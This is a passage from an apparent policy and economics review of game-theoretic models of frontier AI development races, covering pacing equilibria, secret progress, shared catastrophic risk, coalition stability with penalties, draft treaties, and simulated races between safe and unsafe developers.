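- **λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium of this kind do the firms pace forever. A firm that races from the threshold can guarantee itself the racing payoff, because nobody can get ahead of it. This is why the cut-off is the same number as in the comparison of payoffs.
- **λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
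- **λ above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

Unlike the payoff comparison, the upper cut-off concerns what a leader should do if its rival will never slow down. If the leader drops to speed *g*, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. It gains nothing from β, since the rival keeps advancing.

The table applies their formulas to α = 0.3, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, with time in years and payoffs in multiples of current annual profit. These values give cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15.

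| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria | Longest wait for safety | Longest secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing | None | None |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing | 5.2 years | Any length |

When firms are already above the threshold, their choice depends on how long safety will take to catch up. In this model, dangerous systems stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait bear the full risk while their profits stay flat. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally advanced firms will wait up to 3.2 years. If safety needs longer than that, they race, even though they would have paced if they had started sooner.

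In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. Against a rival that always races, a leader gets 0.3396 times its current annual profit if it slows down and 0.3448 times if it keeps racing. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. From a tie on the threshold, joint pacing would give both firms 0.40.

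Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, even safety research that advances at almost full speed does not rule out the racing equilibrium. Racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up, so the risk from racing shrinks along with the gain as *g* approaches 1. For the values in Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3), the formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium at every *g* below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. If the full hazard instead applies as soon as firms cross the threshold, both cut-offs shrink to zero as *g* approaches 1, and any fixed hazard eventually rules out racing.

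The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it moves. Real companies disagree about how much capability is safe, and a firm that puts the threshold higher than its rival does will seem to that rival to be cheating even when it believes it is pacing. The rate *g* is also fixed, so a firm in the model cannot speed up safety progress by moving researchers to safety work.

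### Secret progress

AI companies train and use models internally before they release them. In an extension of the model, a firm's capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk only after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks away in secret builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap.

The last column of the table shows the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium. This lag is one year at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at 0.10, so the less dangerous the race, the sooner rivals need to see each other's progress. Pacing is an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cut-off, and at no lag if it is below the lower one. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so visibility makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

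Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier AI models, follow the work from inside the company.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

David Tan reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first posted in December 2025. Two rivals are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe AGI worth *V*. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

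- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the side that deploys first
- −(1 − π)*D* for the side that comes second

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Each rival wants to be first whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 20. Each side wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 1.25, although deployment only breaks even at 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 4, the expected payoff is −1.8 for deploying first and −4 for letting the rival do so. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the break-even value to 11.25 but leaves the lower threshold at 1.25, so a worse disaster widens the region.

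The two models give different results mainly because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster either way. He leaves out the option of both sides waiting, which both would prefer to −1.8 if it were possible and worth 0. The chance of a safe AGI grows with research time in Tan's model, but he compares both payoffs at a single date, so the comparison omits the safety gained by waiting. In his model, the winner also takes everything and the game ends, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the laggard keeps earning profits and can catch up.

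The same cancellation occurs in one part of Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other cannot lower the hazard by slowing down, because its rival will keep advancing the frontier. Tan's result therefore resembles their racing equilibrium with the alternative removed. He defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should take its rival's acceleration as given. That assumption may be reasonable for a government that expects its rival to deploy next week, but it is less convincing for a contest that will last years, in which each side can see the other slow down.

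Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. His formula does not fully support this prediction, because the probability π does not cancel out. If the accident lowered both sides' estimate of the chance of a safe deployment from 80% to 40%, the value at which they rush to deploy would double from 1.25 to 2.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised the perceived hazard from 0.02 to 0.06 would make pacing possible where it had been impossible.

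His treatment of overconfidence is more persuasive. If a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the size of the disaster matters again, because a larger disaster gives the developer more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own deployment has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If *D* is 20, going first lowers its expected loss by 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it.

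Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. In the example, giving the second-placed side about 44% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy earlier than is in the two sides' joint interest. Collateral of twice *D*, forfeited by anyone who deploys without a safety certificate, would do the same, though Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global disaster.

### Three labs under a common rule

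In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much slower and safer a coordinated industry would be, which the work discussed above does not. In the model, three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff" period. The period begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The earlier a company reaches the end, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all three.

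| Three companies | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The inputs are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has drawn up a plan for pacing. The 50% share is also an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The first row of the table therefore describes inputs, and only the other rows are results.

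The common rule is the share that would be best for the three companies as a group. Under it, they would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff) by 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Some of the gap exists because each company ignores the damage its speed may do to the other two, but most of it comes from competition for the prize.

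The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall under the common rule. If each company first has to count all the damage from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total fall. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the damage responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

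With a 25% risk from racing, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. So the contest is the main cause only if takeoff is very dangerous.

A share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The companies finish in 69 months only because computing power in the model doubles every six months, whatever they do, and grows nearly 3,000-fold by then. Investors would probably not keep paying for this growth if the products barely improved. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Gan finds that without such progress, companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

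### One company's restraint, and the White House Accord

If one of Gan's three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, which is a reasonable result for society when only a third of the industry adopts the rule, though Gan presents it as weak. The difficulty is that, by Gan's formulas, the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

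Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promise safety controls and audits. The model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1%.

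The prediction about speed follows almost directly from the assumptions, because audits in the model cannot delay a release, whereas a real auditor who found a serious problem might. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the Accord's monitoring and oversight will work. A fall of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be a very large benefit from a voluntary agreement, even if the race continued at full speed.

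### When better safety leads to more risk

Companies in Gan's model respond to safer conditions by racing harder. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a preliminary draft, this reaction can outweigh the improvement. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better (once it knows enough to build one), or wait and learn. One of their examples starts with one state ahead and a winner's advantage (*e*) of 0.3:

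- If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20% per attempt, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up. Both then use the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version, the laggard waits, and both turn to the most powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

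Lowering the risk per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are deploying the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger, because neither can switch to a riskier option. Very hostile states reach this point sooner, so safety research may be most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile and were holding back out of fear.

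These results look inconsistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing because the two papers consider different kinds of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any risk, so a firm that paces can advance faster and gives up less by not racing. Stafford and colleagues consider research that makes the most reckless option less dangerous, which gives firms less reason to avoid it.

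### Should rivals see each other's progress?

In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams in that model can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. When a race unfolds over time, they can also use it to see whether a rival has slowed down or sped up again, in time to respond. This is why disclosure helps in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

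It does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 paper *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and whose systems are dangerous only while development continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain.

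They then supposed that each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. Rational firms race until disaster in every equilibrium when trust is low, and almost always stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now prefer to keep going until it sees its rival stop, because it runs less extra risk while waiting. If both firms reason this way, immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium. Detection must be faster still before a firm can stop first, confident that a rational rival will see this and follow quickly.

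Tan expects monitoring to have different effects early and late in a race. Early on, if monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. Later, if it shows the side that is behind that its rival is about to deploy, that side may rush out an unsafe system first. This danger resembles the one in the one-shot models, since both arise when a rival learns that it is in a tight race with little time left to respond.

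The effect of disclosure also depends on what companies disclose. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Monitoring how much computing power they use for safety would not slow them this way, because each could still gain a lead. Gan notes that in practice, publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign competitors.

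For an agreement on pacing, evidence about whether a rival is speeding up is more useful than a ranking of who is ahead, and it has to arrive quickly. How quickly depends on the hazard, the profits at stake and how much the rivals trust each other, and nobody has good estimates of these. If two wary rivals improve their monitoring only a little, they could end up restraining themselves less than before.

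## How coalitions form and what holds them together

In most of the models above, two or three rivals each choose for themselves. When several companies or countries want a common rule, they also have to consider whether each would keep to it once the others had joined. Economists have studied this since the 1990s in the case of pollution, where a country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helped pay for it.

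### Why coalitions without penalties stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if each member does better by staying in than by leaving. In both of Barrett's models, self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

The standard case has *n* identical countries, *k* of which sign an agreement to cut pollution:

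1. Each unit that any country cuts is worth *b* to every country.
2. A country that cuts *q* units pays *cq*²/2.
3. An outsider counts only its own benefit, so it cuts *b*/*c* units.
4. Members count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each cuts *kb*/*c* units.

In units of *b*²/*c*, a member's payoff is *k*²/2 − *k* + *n*. If it leaves, it cuts less, and so do the remaining *k* − 1 members. Its payoff is then *k*² − 3*k* + *n* + 3/2. Staying is at least as good when

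*k*²/2 − *k* + *n* ≥ *k*² − 3*k* + *n* + 3/2, which simplifies to *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side equals (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), so the condition fails for any coalition of more than three countries. The table shows the case of ten countries, with cuts in units of *b*/*c*.

| Members | Total cuts | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
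| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

All ten countries would be far better off in a full coalition than with no agreement, but each would gain 31.5 by being the only one to leave. A stable coalition has at most three members, whatever the values of *n*, *b* and *c*. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that stable coalitions still have only two or three members when several can form side by side. Ten countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

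Countries that deal with one another for decades could, in theory, hold a larger coalition together by threatening to abandon the whole agreement if any country left. But carrying out the threat would hurt the countries that made it, so they would be tempted to forgive the country that left and negotiate again.

### Penalties on outsiders

Nordhaus's remedy was a climate club, whose members put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. To add this to the standard case, suppose that each member imposes a penalty of *p* on every outsider, in the same units as the payoffs. A country that leaves a coalition of *k* then loses *p*(*k* − 1), and staying is at least as good when

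(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 2*p*(*k* − 1), which simplifies to *k* ≤ 3 + 2*p*.

A penalty of 1 per member raises the size of the largest stable coalition from three countries to five, and a penalty of 3.5 keeps all ten countries in the coalition.

A less ambitious agreement needs much smaller penalties. If the ten countries each promise to cut three units instead of ten, a country that leaves gains only 2, so a penalty of about 0.22 per remaining member is enough. Total cuts are 30, nearly twice what the coalition of three achieves without penalties.

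Nordhaus estimated these effects for 15 regions of the world economy, and no region joined a club that had no tariff. In one example, the club requires a carbon price of $25 per ton, and every rich country except the United States has joined. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. At $25 per ton, tariffs of 3% or more secured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club secured very little of those gains unless tariffs were close to 10%, because most countries preferred paying lower tariffs to joining.

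These figures assume that outsiders do not retaliate. They also depend on the fact that small tariffs benefit the country that imposes them. Most sanctions hurt both sides, which gives members a reason to leave the punishing to others. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agreed that a treaty must enforce participation but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

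### What carries over to AI

Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build frontier AI systems, which makes a coalition easier to form. A limit of three members matters little if those three include everyone who could cause a disaster.

However, a coalition that leaves somebody out may achieve much less. Carbon cuts add up, so three countries' cuts help even if nobody else makes any. Precautions in AI add up only if each careless developer is a separate source of danger. With five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster if careless, the total risk is 41%. If three become careful, it falls to 19%. But if only the most reckless developer matters, as in Polborn's model, the risk stays at 10% until all five are careful. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and the usual example is a dyke around an island, which holds back the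 sea only up to the height of its lowest section.

Outsiders can also catch up while members pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, outsiders would probably catch up in a couple of years.

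Weakest-link problems have one advantage over pollution, which is that a coalition of everyone can be stable. Suppose that a developer gains 5 by being careless, and that any carelessness creates a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each developer 100. If everyone else is careful, a developer that leaves the coalition gains 5 but adds 10 to its own expected loss, so it stays. If somebody is already careless, leaving adds no danger, so the developer leaves. The coalition is therefore stable with everyone in it or with nobody in it, which makes this a trust dilemma with more players. Any penalty above 5 for carelessness would make care the better choice in both situations.

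Countries with no frontier developers can help impose that penalty. They give up little by joining, because they are not in the race. Their markets are also worth something to the competitors. If each country could impose a penalty of 1 on a careless developer, six of them would be enough.

As with carbon agreements, the more an AI agreement demands, the harder it is to hold together. A developer gains little by skipping a few weeks of required model testing, so small penalties could be enough to sustain a testing agreement. But it could gain an enormous amount by being the only one to ignore a long moratorium.

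### Ways to change the payoffs

**Side payments** are an obvious way to bring in a reluctant country, especially a laggard that might accept a modest sum because it has little chance of winning. Nordhaus thinks they undermine coalitions. Suppose three countries divide a gain of 300 equally. Any two of them can then propose to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any other division can be overturned in the same way. Finus and McGinty (2015) are more hopeful. In their model, differences between countries can help cooperation, and an agreement with well-designed transfers may achieve a lot in the cases where Barrett expected little. The results seem to differ mainly because Nordhaus lets groups of members reopen the division at will. For AI, this is an argument for fixing the shares in advance and making them hard to change.

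**Shared benefits** work best if members can keep outsiders from enjoying them. A coalition can withhold chips, computing power or access to advanced models from a country that refuses to help, but it can't withhold a lower risk of catastrophe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 survey of possible bodies, suggests that future rules may limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly, so helping those countries meet international standards would also give them greater access. But sharing the technology widely can increase the number of dangerous developers.

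**Conditional entry** addresses the problem of who punishes outsiders by making it a condition of membership. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country write the trade restrictions against outsiders into its own law before joining. A member that stopped enforcing them would lose its membership. Outsiders would then be punished unless members organised to prevent it, whereas under most treaties punishment happens only if members organise it.

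**Control of the chip supply** limits what outsiders can do as well as what they gain. In the weakest-link example, a careless developer without chips adds no danger, even if no penalty would deter it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and listing the chips in a register. Chip controls give outsiders a reason to build their own chip industry, so the controls may work for only a limited time.

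### Five designs

Several proposals combine these methods, including Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens designed a coalition of middle powers in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead rely on deterrence by threatened sabotage, which does not require coalition members.

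| Design | Who joins first | What members get | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A small group of states that regulate AI | Trade in AI products and inputs, and help with monitoring | Members refuse products that contain their AI and may refuse to sell them chips |
| Entente (Amodei) | Democracies | Security and a share of AI's benefits | Members deny them chips, and offer them the benefits if they stop competing |
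| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | Security and supervised use of AI chips | Members deny them chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt their projects |
| Middle-power coalition (Amadori and colleagues) | Countries that cannot win the race | A joint defence against those that might | Members restrict trade with them, superpowers included |
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Nobody | – | Any state close to dominance risks losing its project |

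### Using access to markets

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed international AI body on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The AI body would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Countries that couldn't afford their own regulator could ask the body to monitor companies for them.

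The plan covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The gap is serious if the race is mainly between governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar defence exemptions in many countries' existing AI laws. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, that states will agree on civilian rules sooner than on military ones, and that a civilian regime would be a testing ground for arms control.

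They also concede that the departure of one large market could set off a cascade, because each departure lowers the penalty, *p*(*k* − 1), for the next country considering leaving. As evidence that the design can still last, they cite shipping, where some international rules require members to enforce them at home.

Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition that would use trade to put pressure on the superpowers. It would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, then impose sanctions and eventually economic isolation if a non-member's projects became more dangerous. Middle powers are more important to the chip supply than one would expect from their own AI companies. For example, a single Dutch company makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

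However, the United States or China could retaliate, and many middle powers depend on one of them for trade or defence. A superpower could also offer a single member a good deal to leave. The reply is that members would escalate together, so that none faced retaliation alone, and that countries which cannot win the race have little to lose by opposing it. The second claim seems too strong, because a country under American military protection has a great deal to lose. Nordhaus's calculations leave out retaliation, so they do not lessen this concern.

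Some middle powers might prefer to compete. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that they build advanced AI together. This would keep them from depending on a superpower, but it might add another developer to the race.

### Coalitions against a rival

In Amodei's entente, democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly and keep adversaries from obtaining chips and the equipment to make them. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its other benefits to a widening group of countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

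Critics argue that a coalition against a rival speeds up the race, because a government that expects permanent military inferiority has a strong reason to hurry. Scher and colleagues list the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Supporters reply that a bigger lead gives the leading side time to be careful.

Both claims fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the winner's advantage. If the entente doubles the lead in the earlier example, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. But if the prospect of defeat also becomes twice as bad, safety falls back to 0.25. An entente therefore helps only if it lengthens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises the stakes. Amodei's offer to share the benefits should lower the stakes if adversaries believe it, which may be hard while the same coalition is cutting off their chips.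 The six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated for the United States in 2025 would also leave little time for care.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes both an international AI agency and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The allies would develop AI together while building the institutions to regulate it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

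Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals may restrain one another without any agreement. If a state saw that a competitor was about to gain superintelligence, and with it lasting dominance, it would rather disrupt the project than let it succeed. Since every state knows this, none should try for dominance. In the terms used above, the threat of disruption is a penalty that rivals impose on whoever pulls too far ahead.

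The threat works only if the target believes it, which depends on what the threatening state would gain by carrying it out. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival became dominant, and 30 from retaliation if it disrupted the rival's project. Even if disruption were certain to work, the state would attempt it only if it thought the project was more than 30% likely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a missile launch is a distinct event. Progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and secret, so a state could act too late or attack a project that was never close. MIRI's team gives this scenario its highest rating for the danger of war.

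Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that major powers can already threaten each other's AI projects and would be tempted to do so in a crisis. They therefore favour making the threat predictable, through a shared understanding of what would provoke a response and how far it would go. This would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. Governments would still need to judge how far a secret project had advanced, and nobody has shown that intelligence agencies can do that reliably.

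### Agreements that include the rival

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues starts with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and invite others to join. Its main terms are:

- No party may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
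- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Parties ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify.

The ban on research is the most controversial term, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it regrettable. They justify it by estimating that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, so a limit on computing alone would soon stop working.

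The treaty would also give governments more control over computing and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would hold these powers for decades before the danger they are meant to prevent could arise.

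The treaty's biggest problem is that neither government wants it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But fear of extinction may not be sufficient if each government expects the other to cheat, so the treaty depends just as much on whether inspectors could catch violations. Negotiations might also speed up development temporarily. The draft lets parties keep using existing models, so each side would have a reason to train its largest ones before the limits took effect.

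Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The early stages would resemble a climate club with a low carbon price, because members would give up little and so gain little by leaving.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also starts with the two superpowers. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The plan therefore aims for a delay, whereas the MIRI treaty has no end date. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal. The two countries would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to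 worry about the other cutting corners.

Advocates of faster development reject the plan because they do not believe superintelligence would be so dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that he wants the growth too, but that "you need to avoid the risks involved" to benefit from it. Even if he is right, the deal might not last. A delay from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and either winner might decide the country would do better outside it. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

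## A race game simulated, then played by people and by language models

The models above assume that companies and governments work out their best response to their rivals. A developer may instead copy whatever seems to be working for its competitors. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through this kind of copying. Biologists first used the theory to explain how traits spread through reproduction, and social scientists replace reproduction with imitation.

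In a typical simulation, each player in a population follows one strategy, plays against others, and occasionally compares its earnings with another player's. A player earning *f* copies the strategy of a player earning *g* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(*g* − *f*))), where β measures how strongly players respond to a difference in earnings. If the other player earns 10 more, the chance of copying is 73% when β is 0.1 and 52% when β is 0.01. Players also sometimes switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

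### The rules of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to a race for supremacy in some field of AI:

1. Two developers need *W* steps to finish. In each round, each of them develops either safely or unsafely.
2. Safe development costs *c* and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1.
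3. In each round the two divide an income *b* in proportion to their speeds.
4. Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, and a tie splits it.
5. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The risk is proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.
6. In each round there is a chance that unsafe work comes to light, which costs the developer that round's income.

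In their main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. If no unsafe work is discovered, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe work therefore earns more in the current round whatever the other developer does, and the main reason to avoid it is the setback.

Han and colleagues let players choose among three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

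### When unsafe play spreads

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps to finish, the prize is worth 100 per round. Two safe developers share it and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so their shares are worth 75 per round, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Everyone being safe is better for the developers when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), or

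*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The table applies these formulas to *s* = 1.5 and leaves out the small income from each round.

| Chance of setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Unsafe play, which pays both more |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Unsafe play, though safety would pay both more |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Unsafe play, though safety would pay both more |
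| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Safe play |

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma and the third is a trust dilemma. Unsafe play spreads even in the trust dilemma, because safe players earn more than unsafe ones only when over 82% of their rivals are safe. In the last row, safe players earn more once 18% of their rivals are safe.

Over the long run, imitation favours whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of the two. Economists call that strategy risk-dominant. Against such a mix, safe play earns the average of 50 and 0, while unsafe play earns (1 − *p*) times the average of 150 and 75. Safe play therefore spreads when

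*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For *s* = 1.5, the two cut-offs are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone because developers there all end up worse off by copying one another. They call the range below it the innovation zone and the range above it the compliance zone.

The conditionally safe strategy does not move either cut-off in a short race. A player using it matches an unsafe rival from the second round on, but is already half a step behind by then, so the rival takes the whole prize. The chance of exposure hardly matters either, because exposure costs a developer one round's income and leaves the prize untouched. To deter unsafe play in such a race, a regulator would have to threaten the prize.

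More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With five developers its upper end rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. On this point the race game is closer to the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than to Polborn's.

### When regulation lowers welfare

Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule would do harm in the innovation zone. At a 20% risk, for example, forcing both developers to be safe lowers their payoffs from 60 to 50.

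For some long races, Han and colleagues recommend that policymakers encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less. With a million steps to go, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care more about income. Two safe developers earn 1 per round, and two unsafe ones that nobody checks earn 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 whenever the risk *p* is below 50%. But the conditionally safe strategy can spread at risks as low as 25%, so developers may play safe when they would earn more by taking the risk.

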